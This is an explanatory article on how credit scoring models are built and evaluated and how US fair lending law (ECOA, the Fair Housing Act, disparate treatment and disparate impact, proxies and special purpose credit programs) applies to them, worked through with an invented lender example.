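# Fairness requirements for credit scoring models and the law against discrimination in lending

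## Credit scoring and the laws against credit discrimination

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a loan. Lenders use the estimate to decide whom to lend to and what interest rate to charge. Before scoring, loan officers judged each application from experience, which was slow and produced inconsistent decisions. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), most national lenders in the United States had adopted scoring by the 1970s. In the 1980s the Fair Isaac Corporation and others developed general-purpose scores from the files of credit-reporting agencies, which record how people have handled past debts.

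Congress passed laws against discrimination in lending over roughly the same period. These laws protect people who share a characteristic such as race, sex or age, known as a protected group. Supporters of scoring argue that a formula leaves less room for a loan officer's bias. Critics respond that some factors in the formula may disadvantage minorities even when the lender applies it evenly. The Board's report includes both positions, which can both be true of the same model.

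### How lenders build a credit classifier

A credit classifier is a model that estimates an applicant's chance of default and uses a cut-off to approve or deny them. Its traditional form is the scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact about the applicant. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) describes the usual steps for building a scorecard and follows them to build two from public data on 150,000 borrowers.

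Developers first define the default they want to predict, usually as a payment 90 days overdue within a set period. They then need borrowers whose outcomes they already know, and the standard method is to take two snapshots of the same people's credit records. The Federal Reserve Board built its own model from the records of 301,536 people on June 30, 2003 and December 31, 2004. The earlier records supplied the input variables, and the later ones showed who had fallen seriously behind on payments in the 18 months between. The Board started with 312 candidate variables and kept the 19 that best predicted repayment.

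Developers next cut each variable into ranges, or bins. They commonly require each bin to hold at least 5% of the borrowers, and they want risk to move in one direction from bin to bin, so that a higher income never counts against an applicant. Each bin's weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the share of all repayers who fall in the bin divided by the share of all defaulters who do. In Poretschkin's data, 8.8% of people with a monthly income of up to 2,692 defaulted, and that bin has a weight of −0.30. Among people with an income of at least 9,900, 4.4% defaulted, and the weight is +0.45.

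Logistic regression combines these numbers into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the applicant's weights of evidence, and the developers choose the constants b, w₁, w₂ and so on to fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. They test the fitted model on borrowers whose records they did not use to fit it (Poretschkin held back 30% of the data) and convert it into points. On a sample scorecard in the paper, an applicant who has never paid 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, and one who has done so once gets −13. Income can change the score by only 9 points, from −4 to 5. Poretschkin scales the scorecards so that 20 points double the odds of repayment, which means the 21-point drop for one late payment cuts the odds by about half.

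Machine-learning models are harder to read than a table of points, but they too depend on past loans, which are a skewed sample because a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on scoring small Malaysian businesses, describes this problem and tries a partial check. Its scorecard rated every rejected applicant as medium or high risk, which the paper presents as a sign that the earlier rejections were sound. This check is weak because it shows only that the model's ratings match past decisions, and nobody can observe whether the rejected businesses would have repaid.

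### From a probability to a decision and a price

A lender turns the estimate into a decision by choosing a cut-off. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) gives the example of a 10% cut-off, where the lender accepts anyone whose estimated probability of serious delinquency is 10% or less. A lender can choose the cut-off to match its tolerance for risk, or calculate it from the money it stands to gain or lose. If a repaid loan earns g and a default loses l, the expected profit on a loan with default probability p is (1 − p)g − pl, which is positive when p is below g / (g + l).

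A hypothetical lender earns 200 on each repaid loan and loses 800 on each default, so it breaks even when the risk of default is 200 / 1,000, or 20%. It has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its classifier sorts them into three risk bands without using group membership, and within each band both groups have the same default rate.

| Risk band | Default rate | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Expected profit per loan | Decision |
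|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 600 | 300 | 150 | Approve |
| Middle | 15% | 300 | 400 | 50 | Approve |
| High | 40% | 100 | 300 | −200 | Deny |

The lender approves 900 people from group A (90%) and 700 from group B (70%). Its expected profit is 105,000 on group A and 65,000 on group B, for a total of 170,000.

The invented lender charges everyone the same price, but many lenders sort customers into rating classes by estimated risk and set interest rates and fees by class, as *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve Board argued that this risk-based pricing widens access to credit, because a lender can offer a more expensive loan to someone it would otherwise refuse, and that it reduces the subsidy safer borrowers pay to riskier ones. The invented lender could break even on its high band if it earned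 about 533 instead of 200 on each repaid loan, assuming the higher price did not cause more borrowers to default.

### How lenders measure accuracy

Lenders judge a classifier mainly by how well it ranks people. The most common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve in question plots the share of defaulters a model catches against the share of repayers it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC also has a simpler meaning. Take every possible pair of one defaulter and one repayer, and count the pairs in which the defaulter has the higher estimated risk (C), those in which the repayer has it (D) and the ties (T). Then

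AUC = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and one no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. Some lenders report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and ranks models in the same order.

The other common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS. The model ranks applicants from riskiest to safest. At each point in the ranking, the gap is the share of all defaulters reached so far minus the share of all repayers reached so far. The KS is the largest gap. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the range credit modelers usually accept, with values below 0.2 a sign of a poor model and values above 0.8 a sign that the model may fit its training data too closely.

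If the invented lender gave all 2,000 applicants a loan, it could expect 310 defaults and 1,690 repayments, and its three bands would have an AUC of 0.75. The high band holds 51.6% of the defaulters and 14.2% of the repayers. The difference between these shares is the largest gap, which makes the KS 0.37. But the lender sees outcomes only for the 1,600 people it approves. For them alone, the AUC of the same bands falls to 0.64, because the data no longer include the applicants who were most clearly bad risks. An AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which applicants it covers.

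The AUC and the KS don't depend on whether the estimated probabilities are right. If the classifier doubled every estimate, to 10%, 30% and 80%, the ranking, the AUC and the KS would stay the same, but the lender would turn away the whole middle band and lose 35,000 in profit. Poretschkin warns that when defaults are rare, a model can have a high AUC and still do poorly on the people who default. Both scorecards in that paper have an AUC of 0.85, but they score only 0.37 and 0.36 on average precision, a measure of how many of the people a model flags as risky go on to default.

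Firms measure the performance of their credit models in different ways. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors who work on discrimination testing in American lending. Some of the interviewees' firms used AUC, and others used KS, the share of correct predictions, or a forecast of dollars lost.

### The American statutes

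Four federal laws form the basis of fair lending in the United States. Only two of them, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), forbid lenders to discriminate. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires mortgage lenders to publish data, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires regulators to assess how well banks serve the places where they operate.

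The Fair Housing Act's lending section, the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), applies to anyone whose business includes making or buying loans that are secured by residential property or used to purchase, build, improve, repair or maintain a dwelling. The protected characteristics are race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which mainly concerns families with children.

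The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every kind of credit, including business loans. Its text, in the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, defines a creditor as anyone who regularly extends, renews, continues or arranges credit, or who takes over a loan after taking part in the decision to grant it. The act originally prohibited discrimination based only on sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The act also protects people who have used their rights under consumer credit law. Mortgage lenders must obey both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, while credit card issuers are normally subject only to ECOA. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement ECOA, applies from the application through collection of the debt.

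The disclosure law requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report data on their lending each year and make it public. Regulators and plaintiffs search the data for evidence of discrimination. The CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C) Adjustment to Asset-Size Exemption Threshold* (2026) exempts banks, savings associations and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less from collecting data in 2026. Lenders are also exempt unless they made at least 25 ordinary mortgage loans, or opened at least 200 open-ended credit lines, in each of the two preceding years.

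The Community Reinvestment Act applies only to banks and savings associations with federally insured deposits. Regulators must assess how well each one meets the credit needs of its whole community, including low- and moderate-income neighborhoods, and must consider that record when the institution applies to open a branch. *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2026), a proposal from two federal bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, would revise rules that date largely from 1995. A federal court blocked a 2023 replacement for those rules before it took effect.

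According to Black and colleagues, these laws do not cover companies that only sell credit scores. A bank that buys a score is still legally responsible for the decisions it bases on that score.

### Examinations and complaints

Enforcement of American employment discrimination law depends mostly on complaints. A worker who suspects discrimination goes to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and either sues or gives the worker notice of the right to sue. A rejected borrower can sue too, and ECOA makes a creditor liable for the applicant's actual losses. But rejected borrowers rarely know how the lender treated other applicants or which model it used.

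Financial regulators can act without waiting for that person to come forward. They can routinely send examiners into a lender, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, and tell it to correct any problems they find. If the lender fails to do so, formal enforcement can follow. Lenders' staff interviewed by Black and colleagues said examinations influenced their work more than lawsuits did. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," a lawyer at one institution explained. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common each practice is across the industry.

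Their accounts describe a system that the federal government has since cut back. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, announced in a bulletin that its examiners would no longer look into unequal effects or ask for a bank's own analysis of them. They would still study mortgage data and examine banks for deliberate discrimination. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, made a similar change that August, according to regreport.info's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025). *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*, a note by the law firm Cooley, cites a Bloomberg Law report that the OCC's chief examiner deferred all fair lending examinations through January 31, 2026, in an internal email.

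### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The agencies' changes depend on a distinction between two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, openly or through a stand-in for it. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group.

The invented lender applies one cut-off to everyone and approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. It would be engaging in disparate treatment if it approved middle-band applicants from A and denied those from B. A challenge to the gap in approval rates would have to rest on disparate impact, unless one of the lender's inputs stands in for group membership. Federal law is now unsettled on whether ECOA allows such a claim. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that the agency removed the disparate impact test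 from Regulation B in April 2026 and declared that the act does not recognize disparate impact. Black and colleagues note, however, that courts have consistently found that it does.

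## Using a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it

A lender can commit disparate treatment in its decisions, prices or service, even if it doesn't dislike the group it treats worse. If it charged women more because women in its records defaulted more often than men, that would be disparate treatment even if the records were accurate.

The same rule applies to models. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amended the regulation in April 2026, a lender may consider any information it obtains as long as it does not use that information to discriminate, and a scoring system may not include any protected characteristic except age. Some lenders once scored protected characteristics openly. One lender in the record of a 1974 congressional hearing assigned points for race and national origin. A lender whose formula treats everyone alike may still discriminate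 if its staff have discretion to depart from the formula. If the invented lender's loan officers waived the cut-off for high-band applicants from group A but never for those from group B, the lender would be committing disparate treatment even though its model was neutral.

### The protected characteristics and the exception for age

ECOA and the Fair Housing Act protect overlapping sets of people.

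| Characteristic | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No |
| Age, if the applicant can legally sign a contract | Yes | No |
| Income from public assistance | Yes | No |
| Past use of rights under consumer credit law | Yes | No |
| Disability | No | Yes |
| Familial status | No | Yes |

Age is an exception because a scoring system may use it to predict default if the system is statistically sound. Developers must derive the system from data on past applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and keep revalidating it, though Regulation B sets no schedule for revalidation. The CFPB suggests, as one method, checking the delinquency rate in each range of scores to see whether the system still separates good risks from bad. A lender that relies on its officers' judgment instead may consider age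 only to assess something else that bears on repayment, such as how soon the applicant's income will fall at retirement.

Even a statistically sound scoring system may not count old age against an applicant. Regulation B treats people aged 62 and over as elderly and requires a scorecard to give them at least as many points for age as it gives the most favored younger group. If people aged 45 to 61 get 10 points, the most of any younger group, people aged 62 and over must get at least 10, even if the lender's data would justify only 4. The lender may give them more, and may also offer products only to older people, such as reverse mortgages, which let homeowners borrow against their homes without making monthly payments. Younger applicants have no equivalent protection, so a scorecard can lawfully give a 22-year-old fewer points because of their age.

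### What makes a variable a proxy

A proxy is a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are closely correlated. People use the word for three situations that differ in what the lender intends and why the variable predicts default.

The clearest case is a lender choosing a variable in order to exclude a group. A bank that refuses loans in certain postcodes because Black people live there is treating applicants differently by race, even if its records don't include race. Lenders remain liable for this under the 2026 rule, which covers neutral criteria that act as proxies and that a lender has "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics.

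A variable can also predict default only because it tracks group membership, whatever the lender intended. Suppose the invented lender's applicants live in two districts. Of the 1,000 people in group A, 800 live in North and 200 in South. Of the 1,000 in group B, 200 live in North and 800 in South. Within each group, the default rate is the same in both districts.

| Default rate | North | South |
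|---|---|---|
| Group A | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Group B | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| All applicants | 13.1% | 17.9% |

The rows above the bottom one show that the district adds no information about risk once the lender knows the applicant's group. Without them, the bottom row would suggest that living in South makes an applicant riskier.

Other variables, such as the lender's risk bands, predict default on their own and also correlate with the group. Within each group, high-band applicants default far more often than low-band ones, and a larger share of group B falls in the high band.

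Comparing default rates within each group therefore distinguishes a variable that only tracks the group from one that helps to predict default in its own right. Many real variables do some of both. Whether a variable improves the prediction also depends on what else is in the model. Here the risk bands account for the whole difference in default rates between the groups, so if the districts also have the same mix of bands within each group, the district helps to predict default only for a lender that lacks the bands.

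Under the 2026 rule, only a deliberate choice clearly counts as disparate treatment. It is less clear whether the rule covers a lender that keeps a variable after discovering that it is predictive only because it tracks race, since the rule requires intent and knowledge may not amount to intent.

### Postcodes, schools and shopping

Postcodes are a concern because location has been used to discriminate by race. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) cites research showing that federal appraisal maps once gave the lowest rating to areas with even a small Black population. But a postcode can also carry information unrelated to who lives there. Falling house prices reduce what a mortgage lender recovers after a default, and a factory closure hurts borrowers of every group. To find out whether a postcode is a proxy in a particular model, the lender must compare people of the same group in different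 places.

The names of some schools almost perfectly identify applicants as members of a protected group. Nearly every graduate of a women's college is a woman, so a model that includes the college's name effectively uses sex as an input for those applicants. Comparing their repayment rate with that of women who studied elsewhere tests whether the name predicts anything beyond sex. A lender might instead use the average default rate of a college's former students, the kind of variable at issue in Massachusetts's 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. That average may reflect the earnings a degree leads to, but a lender that uses it also judges applicants by the finances of their classmates' families.

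Shopping data can reveal a protected characteristic even when no single purchase reveals much. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men buy a certain product. In a population that is half women, buying it has a correlation of only 0.2 with sex, and a guess based on it is right 60% of the time. If there are 25 such products, and purchases of them are unrelated among people of the same sex, guessing that anyone who buys more than half of them is a woman and everyone else is a man is right 85% of the time. With 101 products, it is right about 98% of the time. Real purchases are related in other ways, so a lender would need more of them, but large retailers record thousands. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for protected characteristics that other data reveal in this way.

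### How lenders review variables

At the firms that Black and colleagues studied, reviewers first rank models by risk and give the closest scrutiny to those that directly affect consumers, such as models that approve or price loans. They then remove protected characteristics from the inputs, ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and measure how strongly it correlates with a protected characteristic. One regulator described institutions that keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

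This procedure catches obvious stand-ins, but the lender still has to decide how much correlation is too much. Barocas argues that there is no obvious threshold, and that it is not self-evident when a variable is relevant enough to justify using it despite a high correlation. Every product in the shopping example would also pass a check of one variable at a time. A high correlation does not distinguish the district from the risk bands, so the lender has to compare default rates within groups. This requires data on race and sex, which lenders outside the mortgage market usually have to estimate.

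The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) predicts that lenders outside housing will experiment more with variables from alternative data, meaning information outside the usual credit files. It advises them to keep documenting and explaining their models, because they can still be liable for using proxies.

### Does removing protected inputs make a model fair?

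Lenders' reviews put into practice an idea that computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lender discriminates only if its decisions depend on a protected characteristic.
2. A model's decisions depend only on its inputs.
3. Once the lender removes protected characteristics and their close proxies, the remaining inputs carry no information about group membership.
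4. The model therefore cannot discriminate, and its decisions are fair.

A rule proposed by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) would have protected housing-related models from disparate impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close proxies (Xiang 2022). HUD dropped the provision from its final rule. Xiang notes that machine-learning researchers widely consider the provision's approach naive.

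Most critics attack the claim that the remaining inputs carry no information about the group. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that removing the most intuitive proxies from a model leads it to use less intuitive ones. A lender could remove those too, but it would soon be discarding variables it needs. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, make this point about hiring, where the criteria that best predict performance may also sort people by group. In credit, the invented lender would have to give up its risk bands.

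Barocas and Selbst also question what the argument means by discrimination. They describe a tension between two theories of antidiscrimination law. Under the anticlassification theory, discrimination means sorting people by group, so a model that never does this does not discriminate. Under the antisubordination theory, the law exists to stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups in a subordinate position. A supporter of the second theory can accept every fact about the invented lender's group-blind model and still object that it denies 30% of group B and 10% of group A. Adjusting the model's inputs cannot settle this disagreement about the law's purpose.

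Gillis objects that lawful inputs may be biased. "Biased world" inputs accurately record the results of past disadvantage, such as a woman's lower income where employers discriminate against women. "Biased measurement" inputs record a person's situation inaccurately. As evidence that such errors are common in credit files, Gillis cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that 21% of sampled consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of their three credit reports. If errors are more frequent for one group, a model that does not use group membership will still put that group at a disadvantage.

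Removing a protected characteristic from a model can widen a disparity, because the same fact may predict different default rates in different groups. Suppose 200 more people apply to the invented lender, all with short credit histories, and 100 come from each group. Those from group A default at 35% and those from group B at 15%, perhaps because many in group B have repaid debts that no credit agency recorded. A group-blind model would predict a 25% default rate for all 200, which is above the lender's 20% cut-off, so the lender would reject them all. With a group-aware model, the lender would approve the 100 applicants from group B and expect to earn 5,000 on them.

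The law against disparate treatment forbids that model. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone calls it a paradox that a lender must ignore protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the data before they reach the model.

Gillis tests these claims by simulating a lender that uses machine learning to predict default and set mortgage prices. The borrowers' characteristics come from real Boston mortgage applications, but Gillis simulated the defaults by modeling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to match published default rates. The simulation can therefore show that excluding inputs may fail or may increase disparities, but it is weak evidence of how large these effects are in actual lending. Gillis also rejects limiting models to a short list of approved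 variables, because this would reduce accuracy and exclude people whom traditional credit data already serve badly. Gillis recommends that regulators test the prices a model produces instead of restricting its inputs.

Together, these objections show that the argument doesn't always hold, but not that every group-blind model uses group membership in disguise. Fitting a model to predict default brings group membership back in only to the extent that membership helps predict default once the other inputs are known. For the invented lender's original 2,000 applicants, it doesn't help at all, because the risk bands capture the whole difference between the groups. Hidden proxies are more useful to a lender with poorer data, and Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel (2025) observe in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that models without protected characteristics can still inadvertently favor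 some groups.

### The case for blindness

Requiring a model to be blind to a protected characteristic can be worthwhile even if it does not guarantee fair results, partly because anyone with access to the model can check compliance. An examiner can read the list of inputs, or change the applicant's recorded race and confirm that the score stays the same. Testing outcomes is harder, because regulators must first agree on which outcomes to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. Checking for blindness misses disguised proxies, however, so it establishes only that the lender has not used the characteristic directly.

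A blind model also gives two people with the same file the same answer. Under the group-aware model for short credit histories, an applicant from group A would be refused a loan that an applicant from group B with the same file would get. Of the 100 people refused in group A, 65 would have repaid. Critics can rightly reply that every scoring model judges people by the records of others who resemble them, but borrowers can improve their payment records and cannot change their race.

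The most practical argument against letting lenders use race freely is that they could use it to charge some groups more. If the invented lender had no risk bands and knew only each applicant's group, it would have to earn about 104 on each repaid loan to group A and 194 on each one to group B to break even. The 300 people in group B who belong in the low band, and default at only 5%, would pay almost twice as much as group A because of other people's defaults. A general permission to consider race would allow this pricing as well as the more generous kind, so letting lenders use group membership only to widen access requires a narrower permission with conditions.

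### Special purpose credit programs

In 1976, Congress added an exception to ECOA for special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to a defined class of people and may refuse them to anyone outside it. The exception covers programs that a law expressly authorizes for economically disadvantaged people, programs that nonprofits run for their members or for disadvantaged people, and programs that for-profit lenders offer "to meet special social needs" under standards set by the regulator.

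For decades, those standards let a bank limit a program to people of a particular race or sex. The bank needed a written plan that identified the class, and the program had to serve people who probably would not get the credit, or would get it on worse terms, under the bank's usual standards. The invented lender could have used such a program to reach the creditworthy applicants with short histories in group B.

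The 2026 rule, which took effect on July 21, forbids for-profit lenders to use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit program. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but the program must now serve people whom the lender would otherwise deny, not those who would only receive worse terms. The written plan must explain why a program that did not use the protected characteristic would not work. The lender must also have evidence that, without the program, each borrower would not have received the credit because of that characteristic.

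Opponents told the CFPB that no lender could meet this last condition without admitting that it would otherwise break the law. The agency answered that a lender seeking an exemption from ECOA's central prohibition should have to explain why it needs one. The opponents seem to be right about religion and marital status, since denying credit for either reason is already illegal. Age is different because a lender with a sound scoring system can lawfully count youth against an applicant.

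The CFPB justified the ban by finding no evidence of any credit market in which people could not get credit because of their race, color, national origin or sex. Critics had submitted studies of continuing discrimination and of gaps in homeownership, but the agency was asking whether people were shut out of credit altogether, and evidence of worse treatment does not establish that. One weakness in the CFPB's reasoning is its claim that the programs are unnecessary partly because ECOA already forbids lenders to deny credit on these grounds. Congress added race to ECOA's prohibitions and created the exception in the same 1976 law, so it evidently thought that a ban on discrimination might not be enough. The CFPB's better argument is that 50 years of enforcement have changed credit markets and that the act lets the regulator set the standards.

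Federal agencies then withdrew their guidance on these programs. On June 17, 2026, the CFPB revoked a 2020 advisory opinion on how for-profit lenders could set them up. On August 25, seven agencies, including the CFPB, HUD and the Department of Justice, rescinded a 2022 joint statement that had encouraged lenders to offer them. *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) explains that the statement relied on the old version of Regulation B and on HUD guidance no longer in effect. The Federal Reserve, which had also signed the 2022 statement, withdrew it separately, according to Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*.

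Place (2026) reported in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks had ended their programs before the August announcement. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group, opposed the change. In *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026), it repeated its view that programs without race or sex as a criterion would be less effective at widening access to credit. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other advocacy groups had sued the CFPB over the new rule in May, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

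The rule leaves programs run by nonprofits and governments largely unchanged. The CFPB confirmed that for-profit lenders can still aim a program at a low-income or majority-minority area without using the exception, as long as applicants of every race and sex are eligible and the choice of area is not a proxy or pretext for a protected characteristic.

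## The legal test for unequal effects without intent

The disparate impact test lets people challenge a lender's neutral rule for its unequal effects without proving intent to discriminate. A rule with unequal effects is unlawful only if the lender cannot justify it or could achieve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Courts developed the test for employment and later applied it to lending.

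### From Griggs to lending

The legal test comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Until 1965, the company openly confined Black workers at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, to the labor department. The best-paid jobs there paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. When the company ended that policy, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of the labor department. It also required new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests, with pass marks that about half of high school graduates would miss.

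The lower courts found no evidence of a racial motive. But the requirements disqualified Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements measured ability to do the work. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to perform well and win promotions. The Court ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business necessity. It also held that the law does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

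In 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts applying ECOA should use employment cases as a guide, especially on what each side must prove. Regulation B named *Griggs* as the model for its "effects test". The CFPB removed that test in 2026, leaving courts to decide whether ECOA itself contains one.

### The three steps

In 2013, HUD issued a rule that divided a disparate impact case under the Fair Housing Act into three steps. The Supreme Court summarized them in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), usually called *Inclusive Communities*. They apply to a lender as follows.

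| Step | What must be proved | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A specific practice causes a significant disparity | The challenger |
| 2 | The practice is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim | The lender |
| 3 | Another practice would serve that aim with a smaller disparity | The challenger |

The burden of proof can decide a case. In *Inclusive Communities*, a nonprofit argued that a Texas agency awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The trial court required the agency to prove that no less discriminatory way of awarding the credits existed, and the agency lost because it could not. An appeals court reversed that decision because HUD's rule required the nonprofit to prove that an alternative existed. The burden matters as much in lending, because no lender can rule out every possible model. A challenger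 needs to find only one good alternative, but usually has neither the lender's model nor its data.

The lender's burden at step two is less certain under ECOA. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required an employer only to produce evidence of a justification, which the workers then had to disprove. Congress changed this rule for employment cases under Title VII in 1991. But in *Miller v. Countrywide Bank, N.A.* (2008), a federal district court in Massachusetts noted that *Wards Cove* still applies outside Title VII.

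The invented lender approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. A challenger could name the classifier as the practice and, if a court considered the gap large enough, pass step one. The lender would answer that borrowers in its high band default at a rate of 40%, twice its break-even rate. At step three, the challenger could propose approving the high band too, which would close the gap. But those 400 loans would lose 80,000, almost half the lender's profit, so the proposal would not serve the lender's aim. Unless the challenger found a better alternative, the lender would win and could lawfully keep the 20-point gap.

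### What justifies a credit decision

In credit cases, a lender's justification normally has to concern the risk of default. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service, Inc. v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), a federal district court in Illinois held that a lender must show a "manifest relationship" between its practice and the applicant's creditworthiness, meaning that the practice must make the lender's system more predictive. The bank had refused a $230,000 business loan to a car repair shop, partly because its owner, who was Black, had listed five arrests without conviction and one conviction for aggravated battery. The owner argued that considering criminal records had an unlawful disparate impact on Black men.

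The bank won at both of the first two steps. The owner relied on arrest rates in the general population, but the court wanted evidence about otherwise qualified applicants for business loans. The judge acknowledged that this was difficult for the owner, because ECOA stops lenders from asking about race. On justification, the court cited no figures showing that people with criminal records default more often. It accepted that the record was relevant to the owner's judgment and character, and that the federal program guaranteeing the loan required the bank to consider it. The court therefore applied a looser standard than the one it had stated. A lender with a properly validated model would have much better evidence than this bank did.

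Lawyers also cite *Lewis v. ACB Business Services* (1998), a federal appeals court decision, for the principle that ECOA prohibits only decisions based on "characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness". The case is weak authority on disparate impact because it concerned a borrower's claim that a creditor had sued over a debt in retaliation, and the court took the phrase from the act's legislative history.

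Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, conclude from such cases that creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending. This is slightly too strong, since the Illinois court also relied on the requirements of the loan program. Ritter (2012), in *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?*, writes that courts required a practice both to relate to creditworthiness and to serve a legitimate and necessary business objective.

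### Risks outside the borrower's control

A lender may consider a risk that the borrower did nothing to create. Sovern, a law professor, imagines a lender that accepts only people who eat meat, which excludes Buddhists who don't. If the lender could show that meat-eaters were less likely to default, it could keep the requirement. Real disputes are more often about location. In *Cherry v. Amoco*, one of the cases the Illinois court relied on, an oil company gave credit card applicants low ratings if they lived in Atlanta postcodes where it had a poor record of collecting debts. The company won because the challenger's figures described the residents of those postcodes rather than the applicants.

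Suppose a factory closes in South, the district where 800 of the invented lender's 1,000 group B applicants and 200 of its 1,000 group A applicants live. Each risk band is split between the districts in the same proportions. The closure does not affect the low band, but in both groups it raises the default rate of middle-band applicants in South from 15% to 22%. Half of these applicants worked at the factory and now default at 29%, while the other half still default at 15%. The lender has three ways to treat the middle band.

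| Policy for the middle band | Approved from A | Approved from B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 90% | 70% | 143,400 |
| Deny everyone in South | 84% | 38% | 151,000 |
| Deny only former factory workers | 87% | 54% | 160,500 |

None of these applicants caused the closure, but the district now predicts default within each group, so a rule against lending in South would probably pass step two. The rule would fail step three if the challenger showed that the lender could instead ask applicants where they had worked. Asking this would raise profit by 9,500 and let the lender approve 160 more people from group B.

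If the lender could not learn where applicants had worked, the challenger would have to propose approving the whole band, at a cost of 7,600, or 5% of the lender's profit. The law is unclear on whether that is too much, as Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. HUD said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more.

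The Illinois court's standard has a weakness, because it could also admit a variable that predicts default only because it correlates with group membership, as living in South did before the factory closed. Courts could exclude such variables by requiring the lender to compare default rates within each group.

### Prices based on willingness to pay

Some borrowers will pay more than others for the same loan, perhaps because they do not compare offers or because few lenders serve their area. Suppose the invented lender charges an extra 50 to low-band customers who do not compare offers, and that these customers make up 20% of the low band in group A and 40% in group B. If none of them leaves or becomes more likely to default, the lender earns another 11,400. The average price for low-band borrowers rises by 10 in group A and 20 in group B, although both groups default at the same rate.

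The main case against such pricing is *Miller*. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, calculated a rate from objective measures of risk and then let loan officers and brokers add charges at their discretion. Borrowers alleged that its Black customers were more than three times as likely as white ones to get a high-cost home loan, and that credit risk explained only part of the difference. Countrywide argued that it was selling loans for what people would pay. The court found this "market forces" argument troubling, since Congress had passed the antidiscrimination laws because the market had not corrected discrimination.

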